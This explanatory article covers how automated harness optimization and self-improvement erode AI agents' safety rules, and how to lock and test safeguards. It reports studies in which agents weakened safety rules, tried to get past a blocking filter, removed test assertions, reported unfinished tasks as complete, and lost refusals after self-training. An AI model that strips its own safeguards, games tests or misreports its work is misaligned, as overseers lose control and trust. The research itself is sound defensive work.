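- **Account check.** After logging in, the agent checks that the account belongs to the requester.
- **General ban.** The agent must use only the requester's login details and never act on anyone else's account.

The researchers tested all 16 combinations of these rules. The table shows how often two models misused a login in the traps under eight of them:

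| Rules in the harness | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 0% | 0% |
| All except the owner label | 0.8% | 36.7% |
| Owner label only | 0% | 13.3% |
| Matching only | 0.8% | 60.0% |
| Account check and general ban | 5.8% | 33.3% |
| General ban only | 16.7% | 46.7% |
| Account check only | 41.7% | 40.0% |
| None | 69.2% | 60.0% |

So and colleagues call a harness *protected* if misuse occurs in at most 5 per cent of traps. For DeepSeek, either the owner label or matching is enough alone. If S is the set of rules in the harness and h(T) is the misuse rate with only the rules in T, the margin is

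m(S) = min { |S \ T| : T ⊆ S and h(T) > 0.05 }.

The formula gives the margin, which is the smallest number of rule deletions that leaves the harness unprotected. Under DeepSeek, the harness with all four rules stays protected after any single deletion. Deleting both the owner label and matching leaves it unprotected, with a misuse rate of 5.8 per cent, so the margin is 2.

Deleting only the owner label is a masked deletion. Misuse rises from 0 to 0.8 per cent, well within the limit, but the margin falls to 1 because also deleting matching would leave the harness unprotected. Deleting only the general ban instead leaves the margin at 2.

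The exact margin depends on how the researchers define harm. A misuse rate of 5.8 per cent is barely over the limit, and with a limit of 10 per cent the margin would be 3. The program also counts the account check itself as misuse whenever the agent has already logged in to the wrong account. If it did not, the margin would also be 3.

The margin also depends on the model. The same four rules have a margin of 1 for Qwen3-30B, a weaker model that relies heavily on the owner label, because deleting that one rule leaves it unprotected.

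### Why a small audit misses a masked deletion

A gate could also check for harm. In most of the experiments, a batch had 40 tasks, of which about four were traps. After a masked deletion, the child's misuse rate is at most 5 per cent by definition, so it can cause harm that the parent avoids in at most 5 per cent of traps. The probability that four independent traps reveal any new harm is therefore at most

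1 − 0.95^4 ≈ 0.19.

With DeepSeek, such deletions caused new harm in only 1.6 per cent of traps, which lowers the chance of detection with four traps to about 6 per cent. Deletions that left the harness unprotected caused new harm in 42 per cent of traps, and at that rate four traps would reveal the harm about 89 per cent of the time.

A larger audit that ran parent and child on about 200 traps would have an 80 per cent chance of detecting new harm that occurs in 0.8 per cent of traps. But a gate that allows misuse of up to 5 per cent would still accept the child, since the child is safe under the current model. Someone would have to test the child with another rule removed to discover the lost margin.

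### Deletions that pass by chance

So and colleagues ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of them, a program tried to delete one randomly chosen rule in each round, usually for eight rounds, and the gate allowed or blocked each deletion. In the other 18, DeepSeek rewrote the harness freely to make it cheaper to run. The planted deletions show what a gate lets through, but not how often a real proposer would try to delete a rule.

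In AppWorld, the four rules had little effect on how many tasks DeepSeek solved, so whether a deletion passed depended largely on luck, which So and colleagues call *drift*, a term from population genetics. The same harness can score differently on the same tasks because the model's answers vary between runs. If two identical harnesses tie on a fifth of batches, each wins 40 per cent of them, so a gate that accepts any higher score would accept a child with no real change 40 per cent of the time. The gate actually accepted 36 per cent of such children and 63 per cent of masked deletions from the same parents.

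Five of the six loops with this simple gate ended unprotected, four of them with no rules left. Their final harnesses solved 36 per cent of a fresh set of ordinary tasks, while the original solved 40 per cent, so the deletions brought no lasting benefit.

A stricter gate accepts the child only if its advantage is statistically significant. It counts the tasks that only one of the two versions solves and calculates the probability that a fair coin would favour the child at least that strongly. If the child alone solves five tasks and the parent alone solves none, this probability is 0.5^5, or about 3 per cent, and the child passes. With four tasks to none, it is about 6 per cent and the child fails.

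This gate accepted only 2 of 42 masked deletions, and none of its six loops ended unprotected. But it also rejected most useful changes. An edit with a true gain of 7.5 percentage points in task success passed 8 per cent of the time, compared with 96 per cent under the simple gate. The gate doesn't stop drift completely either. For this gate, So and colleagues project a 19 per cent chance that the harness will be unprotected after 64 rounds, and a 77 per cent chance after 200.

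### Deletions that improve the score

A significance test gives little protection when a safeguard makes tasks harder to solve, because deleting it brings a real gain, an effect that So and colleagues call *selection*. They studied it in OpsSim, a simulated service where the agent clears out old entries and the traps tempt it to delete entries still in use. One of the agent's four rules is to ask an entry's owner before deleting it. With a limit of three steps per task, DeepSeek solved 30 per cent of ordinary tasks under all four rules and 100 per cent with none.

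For DeepSeek and two of the OpenAI models tested, the rule to ask the owner was the only one that gave enough protection by itself. When a program proposed deleting that rule from the full set of rules, the deletion passed the significance gate in 15 of 20 cases.

With four steps per task, the rules did not reduce the number of tasks DeepSeek solved. The researchers could then control how many tasks the ask-owner rule makes an agent fail by having the owner not reply on a chosen share of them. Suppose the owner does not reply on 15 per cent of tasks. Only a child without the rule solves those tasks, and the significance gate requires at least five of them. A batch of 20 contains three on average and at least five about 17 per cent of the time, while a batch of 40 contains six on average and at least five about 74 per cent of the time.

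The same reasoning applies to other gains. If g is the average gain in task success, n the number of tasks and σ the standard deviation of the difference between child and parent on one task, the strength of the evidence is roughly

z = g√n / σ.

With four times as many tasks, a deletion needs only about half the gain to pass. The table shows how many of six loops with the significance gate ended unprotected:

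| Task success lost because of the rule | 20 tasks per batch | 40 tasks | 120 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | not tested | 0 | 5 |
| 8% | not tested | 1 | 5 |
| 15% | 0 | 6 | not tested |

The 120-task batches came from a pool of 60 tasks, so many tasks appeared more than once. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 accepted deletions. The figures in the last column are therefore less certain than the comparison between 20 and 40 tasks.

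These larger batches measured task success more accurately. They also made the safeguard easier to lose, because the gate counted the tasks the safeguard left unsolved but not the harm it prevented.

When DeepSeek rewrote the harness freely, it rarely deleted a whole rule and more often relaxed one. For example, one version of the account check applied only when the owner of a noted login was uncertain. When it was the only rule in the harness, this version allowed misuse in 63 per cent of traps, compared with 38 per cent for the original. The gates accepted ten edits to safety text in these loops, and seven of them relaxed a check. On fresh tasks, the ten edits raised task success by 7.5 points on average.

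### Reusing the harness with a weaker model

A company might optimize a harness with one model and later switch to a cheaper one. So and colleagues therefore tested the harnesses that DeepSeek's AppWorld loops had produced with other models. The table shows the results for six loops under each gate:

| The gate accepts a child with | Loops that ended unprotected (DeepSeek) | Average final margin (DeepSeek) | Misuse with Qwen3-30B |
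|---|---|---|---|
| A higher score | 5 | 0.33 | 48% |
| A higher score and no new harm in the batch's traps | 1 | 0.83 | 40% |
| A higher score and no new harm in 120 trap runs | 0 | 1.17 | 21% |
| A higher score and protection after removing any one rule | 0 | 1.33 | 4% |
| A significantly higher score | 0 | 1.83 | 0.4% |

The audit of 120 trap runs kept all six harnesses protected under DeepSeek, but five of them ended with a margin of 1. The same audit worked much better where safeguards did not overlap. In a version of OpsSim with only one rule against each kind of trap, the audit rejected all 23 deletions that the simple gate would have accepted.

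The comparison between gates is fairest among harnesses that were still protected under DeepSeek. With these harnesses, Qwen3-30B misused logins in 30 per cent of runs when the gate had no significance test and in 0.4 per cent when it had one. Misuse depended on which rules were left. It occurred in 2 of 200 runs with harnesses that kept the owner label and at least one other rule, and in 89 of 200 with harnesses that lacked the owner label.

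Qwen3-30B solved about 5 per cent of ordinary AppWorld tasks, so few companies would choose it for this work. With GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, which could do the tasks, the gap was only 2.5 points. The experiment shows that a lost margin can lead to harm when the model changes, but the large effect comes from models poorly suited to the job.

### Rules that are present but do not work

GEPA, a widely available prompt optimizer, proposes its own edits. When So and colleagues ran it three times on the AppWorld harness, they scored only task success. GEPA accepted an edit if the new version did better on four tasks, then returned the version that scored best on 27 others. The gains of up to 22 points on those 27 tasks disappeared on new tasks.

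All three final harnesses kept the credential rules word for word. One was identical to the original, but in the other two, GEPA had rewritten the notes as instructions to log in with the stored details. DeepSeek still followed the rules and caused no harm, but Qwen3-30B misused logins in 2 of 40 runs with one harness and 5 of 40 with the other, compared with 0 of 80 with the original. These counts are small, but they show how an added sentence can weaken an unchanged rule.

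A language model that checked the edits for weakened safeguards missed this change. It flagged 17 rewrites of the credential rules, but 13 of them had made a rule stricter. It also marked every rule in the two harmful harnesses as intact.

Kumar, Talreja and Jha (2026), cited by So and colleagues, argue that the presence of a safety check does not show that it still works. They propose a *semantic floor*, a test that an edited check still behaves like a trusted reference version. *Bounded Loops* (2026) gives practical evidence for their argument with 14 recorded cases of *hollowing*, in which a file kept its structure but lost its content and still passed a gate that examined only structure.

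A semantic floor could catch hollowing, but one that tests only the current harness under the current model can't reveal a masked deletion. For AppWorld, So and colleagues projected the effect of a gate that required each child to stay protected. In that projection, the harness never became unprotected, but its margin fell to 1.

### Two remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy that So and colleagues tested is to freeze the safety text. After each edit, the system restores the parent's safety rules before it runs the child. In four loops with free rewriting, all the rules survived and the final harnesses solved 73 per cent of ordinary tasks, more than under any other gate in these loops. Misuse was zero with DeepSeek and 1.9 per cent with Qwen3-30B. In OpsSim with three steps per task, freezing only the ask-owner rule kept all six loops protected but lowered task success by 5 points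 compared with the simple gate.

Freezing requires someone to know which text matters for safety, and it doesn't stop the proposer from adding contrary advice elsewhere. One of the four harnesses gained a tip that discouraged extra account checks. The gate needs protection as well, and *Falsifiable Release Gates for Self-Improving Systems* (2026) uses one that the loop cannot edit.

The other remedy tests the margin directly. Before accepting a change to the safety text, the gate removes each of the child's rules in turn and runs the rest on 30 traps. It accepts the child only if the harness stays protected every time. If these tests were exact, every accepted child with whole rules deleted would have a margin of at least 2. Checking four rules takes 120 runs, about as many as the large harm audit, and this method kept more rules than the audit in all six comparable loops.

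With the method, no loop in AppWorld ended unprotected, and task success did not fall. In OpsSim with three steps, every loop also stayed protected, but the three rules the method retained lowered task success by 35 points. Whether the protection justifies that loss depends on how harmful a wrong deletion would be.

With only 30 traps per test, the method wrongly passes a harness with a true misuse rate of 10 per cent about 18 per cent of the time. The method also missed weaker wording, and in all three free-rewriting loops that used it, the gate let the matching rule become less strict. When the researchers ran the tests with Qwen3-30B instead of DeepSeek, the gate rejected every deletion, because no single rule protects that model reliably.

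So and colleagues recommend keeping the most important safeguards outside the optimizer's reach and auditing the harness again after any change of model.

### Failed predictions and narrow tests

So and colleagues recorded 177 predictions in advance. Of these, 113 held, 49 failed, 9 held in part, and they could not score the other 6. Only 7 of the 14 tests behind the main claims turned out as predicted. None of the other 7 reversed a claim, and two of those 7 showed a stronger effect than expected.

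Small audits can also miss a deletion when no other safeguard masks it. When safeguards did not overlap, five of six loops ended unprotected despite a gate that rejected any new harm in its few traps. The researchers had expected the gate to protect every loop. However, each rule blocked only one of four kinds of trap, and a batch often contained no trap of the relevant kind.

The researchers proposed drift as the explanation for AppWorld only after an expected selection effect did not appear there in a second sample. Drift is still plausible, because the simple gate also accepted many edits that changed nothing. In OpsSim, their simulation correctly predicted how batch size would affect the loss of protection before they ran those loops.

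The study's main limit is its scope. It covers two simulated environments, each with one type of harm and four written rules, and most of the deletions were planted. It does not estimate how often real products lose safeguards.

Strong models may also avoid a harm without a written rule against it. In a simulated shop, the researchers deleted the instruction to get a customer's confirmation before changing any records, and DeepSeek still asked before all 136 changes. The model's default behavior hid the effect of the deletion, which would matter only with a model that doesn't ask unless instructed.

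### Safety lost through experience and self-training

Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, studied self-improvement that adds memories or changes the model's weights. They had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through SWE-bench for three rounds and summarize useful strategies from its attempts. With those summaries in its context, the agent refused 54.4 per cent of requests to write harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent, and the attack success rate rose from 0.6 to 20.6 per cent. The remaining quarter of its responses counted as neither refusals nor successful attacks. The model's weights had not changed, so the drop in refusals came from text added to help it solve coding tasks.

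Self-training can also weaken refusal. Shao and colleagues tested models that had trained on coding tasks they generated themselves, and all of them became less safe. When the researchers repeated the training on two small Qwen models and tested them every ten steps, the share of safe responses to harmful requests gradually fell over 200 steps. After self-training, a computer-use agent carried out harmful instructions that it had previously refused.

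*Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the term *progressive envelope degradation* for a similar pattern in harnesses. A series of changes weakens verification and expands the agent's authority, but the full loss isn't visible in any single change.

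## How to mark and lock parts that must survive

When So and colleagues froze an agent's safety text, the agent could not delete it, even if the deletion would have raised its score. A comment reading "do not delete" gives no such guarantee, because it works only if the agent reads it and obeys. There are five kinds of protection for a safeguard, and they differ in what enforces them:

- **A note to the reader**, such as a comment or a line in a rules file. It depends on the person or model editing the code.
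- **A statement in the optimizer's own language.** The optimizer's own rules then forbid the deletion, as when a C programmer erases a password with `memset_explicit`.
- **A lock outside the optimizer's reach**, such as a read-only file, a tool permission or a required approval from the file's owner. Another program or person refuses the change.
- **A test that fails when the part is missing.** The acceptance gate runs the test and rejects the change.
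- **A record of why the part exists.** It blocks nothing, but it helps people decide whether a deletion is safe.

### Five protections for one function

Suppose the shop's programmers move the quantity check into a file of its own, `validation.py`:

```python
Quantity = NewType("Quantity", int)

def check_quantity(quantity: int) -> Quantity:
    # Keep: an order for -3 books makes the shop owe money.
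    if quantity < 1:
        raise ValueError("order at least one book")
    return Quantity(quantity)
```

The order function, in another file, calls it:

```python
def place_order(book: str, quantity: int):
    save_order(book, check_quantity(quantity))
```

The programmers declare that `save_order` accepts only a `Quantity`, not an ordinary number. A type checker, a tool that inspects code without running it, reports an error if someone passes the raw number instead. The shop also requires the owner of `validation.py` to approve any change to that file, and it has a test that orders −3 books and expects an error. The table shows what each protection does on its own against three edits:

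| Protection | Delete the `if` statement | Delete the call in `place_order` | Change `< 1` to `< 0` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comment | Depends on the reader | Probably misses it, being in another file | Depends on the reader |
| `Quantity` type | Misses it | Stops it | Misses it |
| Owner approval for `validation.py` | Holds it for approval | Misses it | Holds it for approval |
| Test with −3 books | Stops it | Stops it | Misses it |
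| Written record | Misses it | Misses it | Misses it |

The test works best, but an agent could delete it along with the check. An agent could also get past the type checker by writing `Quantity(quantity)` in the order function, which applies the label without checking anything. Requiring a person to approve changes to the tests and the order function as well would prevent both, but then even ordinary changes to the order function would have to wait for approval.

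A record of why a part exists helps its owner decide whether to allow its deletion. It might read, "The shop must reject quantities below one, because the price calculation turns them into debts. Reconsider if we start recording returns as negative orders." Without the record, the owner may approve a harmful deletion or refuse a sensible one.

Not all five methods work with every optimizer. Compilers ignore comments, and model weights can't contain them. Developers can exempt chosen weights from compression and test whether the model still refuses harmful requests. A harness can pin a rule so that compaction doesn't change or remove it.

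### How often agents follow written rules

Projects usually put their notes to coding agents in a rules file, such as AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md, which the agent's software loads at the start of each session. In *Do They Do as They Are Told?*, Voria, Kashiwa and colleagues (2026) compared such files with 6,541 commits (saved changes) that agents made in 268 projects. They used a language model to extract the rules and write a script for each one that checks whether a commit complies.

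Of the 2,053 rules that could be tested against at least one relevant commit, agents followed 54.4 per cent every time, 37.3 per cent never and only 8.3 per cent sometimes. Spot-checking a few rules therefore reveals little about compliance with the others. Average compliance was 49.2 per cent for rules about testing and 63.6 per cent for rules about how to write the code.

Part of this all-or-nothing pattern arises because a quarter of the rules had only one relevant commit. But among rules with at least five, 86 per cent were still at one extreme or the other. Errors in the scripts are a bigger problem. When the researchers checked 94 scripts by hand, only 67 tested the rule correctly. The most common mistake was testing a rule too strictly, so agents may have followed some of the rules they were recorded as never following. Other scripts were too lenient, and only 18 of the tested rules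 concerned security, so the figures are a rough guide to how agents treat safeguards.

### A rules file compared with a filter

In *Markdown Is Not a Firewall*, Dhuri (2026) tested a 278-word file of security and coding rules, after depositing the hypotheses and analysis code in a research archive. Four agents worked on small web applications: Claude Code, Codex CLI, Gemini CLI, and OpenCode with a DeepSeek model. Claude Code completed 20 projects and the other three about 12 each, with three tasks per project. Each agent worked with the rules file, with a neutral file of about the same length, and with no rules file. Dhuri scored the results with tests the agents could not read.

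Automatic checkers flagged 31 places in the agents' code, but all were false alarms, so the rules file had no bugs to prevent. With the rules file, three agents' scores on the hidden tests changed by less than 2.5 percentage points, but Codex CLI's fell from 99.0 to 67.7 per cent.

Codex CLI applied one of the rules too broadly. The rule required a unique key for any operation a caller might retry, such as a payment, so that it would not happen twice. Another line required agents to implement exactly what each task asked. Codex CLI demanded the key even where the task had not mentioned one, and the hidden tests never sent it. In 11 of 36 steps, it reported the task complete although its work failed more than half of the hidden tests. Its reading of the rule was defensible, so the result shows how differently agents can interpret a sentence and doesn't show that Codex CLI is careless.

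Three of the agents also faced four temptations: a forbidden route around a refused request, a destructive shortcut, an instruction planted in the project, and a recommendation to install an invented software package. For the first three, Dhuri put a filter between the agent and a simulated service. The filter blocked requests on a fixed list and used no language model. Agents tried to get past it in 5 of 90 runs, three without the rules file and two with it, and it stopped them every time. All five attempts came from OpenCode. With the neutral file and no filter, the same kinds of request reached the service in 7 of 45 runs.

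These numbers don't show whether the rules file prevents forbidden requests. A mistake in a script left the filter on in both the runs with the rules file and those with no file, so Dhuri could count attempts but not successes. One result suggests the file can help. In the test with the destructive shortcut, a login token that OpenCode had found in the project reached the service in all five runs without the file and in none of the five with it, though the filter blocked one attempt. Dhuri had also switched off the agents' own permission prompts, which might have stopped some requests.

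The study also screened for test tampering by looking for assertions removed from existing tests, new skip markers, and cases where an agent's version of the tests passed while the originals failed. It flagged 45 of 504 steps, in which agents had removed 101 assertion lines. The flagged share was 8 per cent with no file, 11 per cent with the rules file and 7 per cent with the neutral one. No agent added a skip marker, and the altered tests never passed where the originals failed. Many of the removals may therefore have been ordinary updates. None of the rules in the rules file mentioned tests, so the experiment doesn't show whether a rule against deleting them would work.

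### Turning a sentence into a lock

Software can enforce some written rules. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code enforces permission rules, whereas CLAUDE.md only influences what the model tries to do. A team can therefore forbid edits to the `tests` folder instead of asking the model to leave it alone. The ban should also cover shell commands, because an agent that cannot use its editing tool may still be able to overwrite a file with a command. Teams can also write *hooks*, commands that Claude Code runs at fixed points. Anthropic says these run whether or not the model would have chosen to run them.

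Most security rules have no such built-in equivalent. Yan (2026), in *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny*, examined 481 public CLAUDE.md files and estimated that only 4 to 16 per cent of their security rules had a matching built-in control, depending on how close the match had to be. Claude Code can block `npm publish`, for example, but it has no matching control for "Never put customer secrets in logs", because something has to judge what counts as a secret. Developers get no warning about which of their rules are not enforced.

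A custom check can cover more rules. *ContextCov* (Sharma, 2026) used language models to turn written rules into programs that block forbidden commands, search the code for banned patterns or check dependencies between modules. On 300 repair tasks, agents complied with 88.3 per cent of the constraints when these programs reported violations to them, and 67.0 per cent when they had only the written rules. But a generated check can be based on a misreading of the rule, as Voria and colleagues' scripts often were, so someone should review it before it blocks work.

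### Protecting the tests

The system in *Test-Driven AI Agent Definition (TDAD)* (2026) makes the visible tests read-only before the agent starts and keeps a second, hidden set in storage that the agent's environment never connects to. After the agent finishes, a separate environment runs the hidden tests.

Another method lets the agent edit anything and then discards its changes to the tests. The harness in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* (2026) waits for the agent to exit, restores the original test files, removes any new files that would collide with the hidden tests, and adds those tests. It also checks that the test program can find them and fails the attempt if none are found, so an empty test suite can't count as a success.

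*Introducing Consort* (Hartman, 2026) describes a development system that locks the tests for each unit of work. An ordinary program, not a language model, decides which step comes next, and a person must approve the work at set points. The lock lasts for only one unit, so people can still change a test when its requirement changes. Hartman expects this to make code easier to maintain, but leaves that hypothesis to a future experiment.

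Locked tests can still be bad tests. *AuraForge* (2026) runs each agent-written security test suite on a program with a known vulnerability and on the repaired version. It accepts the suite only if at least one test fails on the first and passes on the second. Even when a test is good and locked, an agent can write code that recognizes the test's input, as some models did in ImpossibleBench, so hidden tests are a useful addition.

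### Anthropic's advice for long tasks

For work that spans more than one context window, Anthropic recommends having the model write the tests first and track them in a structured file. It also suggests telling the model that "it is unacceptable to remove or edit tests". The model could still ignore that instruction, so a team that depends on the tests should also lock them.

Anthropic describes a harness for building applications over several hours that uses a separate agent to judge the work, because agents tend to praise their own. When an engineer later tried to simplify the harness, a radical cut made the results worse and left it unclear which parts had been necessary, so the engineer removed one part at a time instead. With the newer Claude Opus 4.6, the harness no longer needed to divide the work into short sprints, and the judging agent helped only on tasks near the limit of what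 the model could do alone.

This is a sensible way to remove parts that make up for a model's weaknesses. It is riskier for safeguards, because the engineer judged each removal by the quality of the finished application, and removing a dormant safeguard may not affect that quality.

Advice on written rules is also changing. Anthropic's *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* recommends relying more on the model's judgement, and explains that early versions of Claude Code used very strong instructions to avoid disasters such as deleted files. *Agent Harness Engineering*, a blog post by the software engineer Osmani, recommends adding a rule only after a real failure and removing it only when a capable model makes it unnecessary. That keeps rules files short, but it's a poor policy for harms that a team must prevent the first time. Osmani's example rule, "never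 comment out tests; delete them or fix them", also permits an agent to delete a test that is protecting something.

### Finding safeguards that no test defends

Mutation testing can show which safeguards have no test to protect them. It works as follows:

1. Run the tests on the unchanged program and confirm that they all pass.
2. Make a copy with one small change, called a *mutant*. Tools typically delete a statement, reverse a condition or shift a limit by one.
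3. Run the tests on the mutant. If any test fails, the tests have *killed* the mutant. If they all pass, the mutant has *survived*.
4. Repeat this with other changes, then examine each survivor to see whether a test is missing.

Suppose the shop has two tests, one that orders two books and expects success, and one that orders −3 and expects an error. Four mutants of the line `if quantity < 1` give these results:

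| Mutant | Order for two books | Order for −3 books | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check deleted | Accepted | Accepted | Killed |
| `quantity > 1` | Rejected | Accepted | Killed |
| `quantity < 0` | Accepted | Rejected | Survived |
| `quantity <= 1` | Accepted | Rejected | Survived |

The *mutation score* is the share of mutants killed, here 50 per cent. A test that orders zero books would kill the third mutant, and a test that orders one book would kill the fourth. Some mutants can't be killed. For whole numbers, `quantity <= 0` means the same as `quantity < 1`, so no test can distinguish them, and a person may have to recognize that they are equivalent.

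If a program has 2,000 possible mutants and its tests take 30 seconds, running them all takes almost 17 hours. Deleting only the 50 functions that validate input or check permissions, one at a time, takes 25 minutes. If the tests still pass after a deletion, that suggests the safeguard has no working test. The safeguard may still be useful, because another one may be masking its loss.

Agents can write the missing tests. *Testuary* (2026) lets an agent edit a test suite and measure its mutation score, but keeps the program read-only, so the agent cannot raise the score by simplifying the program. Someone should still read the new tests, because if the shop's check wrongly accepted zero books, an agent that wrote tests to match the current program could protect the mistake.

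### Unused code in aircraft

RTCA, an American aviation standards body, issued the guidance document DO-178C in 2011. Regulators accept it as a way to show that aircraft software is safe. It requires *traceability*, which means developers must be able to follow each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it, and follow both back to the requirement.

For the more critical software, developers also measure which parts of the code run during tests based on the requirements. When some code never runs, they have to find out why:

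- If a requirement covers the code but no test triggers it, they add a test.
- If the code is needed but nobody wrote down the requirement, they add the requirement and then a test.
- If the code serves no requirement, they normally remove it. This includes *dead code*, which exists through a development error and cannot run in any configuration of the aircraft.
- If the code is *deactivated*, they may keep it. Deactivated code traces to a requirement but, by design, either never runs in the current product or runs only in certain configurations. Developers must show that it can't start by accident, or test it in the configurations that use it.

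DO-178C also warns against mistaking defensive code for dead code. An untested quantity check would belong in one of the first two groups, because the shop needs it. Knight Capital's Power Peg function would have belonged in one of the last two, so Knight would have had to remove it or make sure nothing could switch it on.

For the most critical software, developers must also separately verify any compiler-produced instructions that they cannot trace to the source code. Few web shops could afford all this, but a short list that links each serious harm to a safeguard and a test would cost much less. The method is harder to apply to a language model, because nobody can trace a single weight to a requirement.

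### Which objections have an answer

Marks go out of date. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) built 40 projects whose rules file asked for one coding convention while the code used another. Claude Code and Codex CLI followed the outdated file in 90.1 per cent of their choices. Claude Code pointed out the conflict in 79 of 80 runs but usually followed the file anyway. In 20 of its 80 runs, Codex CLI went further and changed the project's code to fit the outdated file. After 17 of these 20 rewrites, the original tests no longer passed.

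Xu and Wu added one sentence to the user's instructions, telling agents to follow the code when it disagrees with the documentation and to report the disagreement. The share of choices that followed the code rose from 4.2 to 91.4 per cent. This works well for conventions, but it could be dangerous for safeguards. If someone has deleted the quantity check and the rules file still requires it, the code is wrong. For safety rules, the agent should report the conflict and wait for a person to decide.

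Marking everything would protect a lot of clutter and hide the marks that matter. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents* (2026), a survey of rules files, rules made up 52.6 per cent of an average project's statements to its agents. Overmarking is the easiest problem to solve. A team can require every mark to state a harm, an owner and a condition for removing the protection, and delete marks that don't.

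Marking a safeguard can preserve its text without preserving its effect. GEPA left an agent's login rules unchanged, but its other edits led a weaker model to break them. Behavioural tests can detect this problem when testers can trigger the harm safely, such as by placing a negative order in a test copy of the shop. They can only partly check a language model's refusals, because no test set includes every harmful request.

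The hardest objection to marking and locking parts is that someone must first know which parts matter. Testing for harms helps because it can protect code that nobody has identified as important. For example, a test that fails if any order makes the shop owe money protects whatever code prevents this. Mutation testing can also draw attention to a forgotten check. But none of these methods, including marks and locks, protects against a harm that nobody has thought of.

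### When to check again

Even a protected safeguard needs a fresh check when the system around it changes. Voria and colleagues recommend testing compliance with written rules separately for each coding agent, and Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents* warns that a harness's assumptions about its model can go stale as models improve. Three kinds of change should trigger a check:

| Change | What may be different | What to test |
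|---|---|---|
| A new model | Whether it follows the rules, and which safeguards cover for each other | The harms, with all safeguards in place and with each one removed in turn |
| A new stored format, such as fewer bits for the weights or the cache | Which requests the model refuses | Its answers to harmful and harmless requests, compared one by one with the old version's |
| A new harness | Whether the rules still reach the model, and which actions the tools allow | A task long enough to trigger compaction, and an attempt to edit a locked file |

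Teams are likely to forget these checks unless something enforces them. They can store the model's name, the format and the harness version with the last safety results, and have the release program stop if any of the three has changed since.
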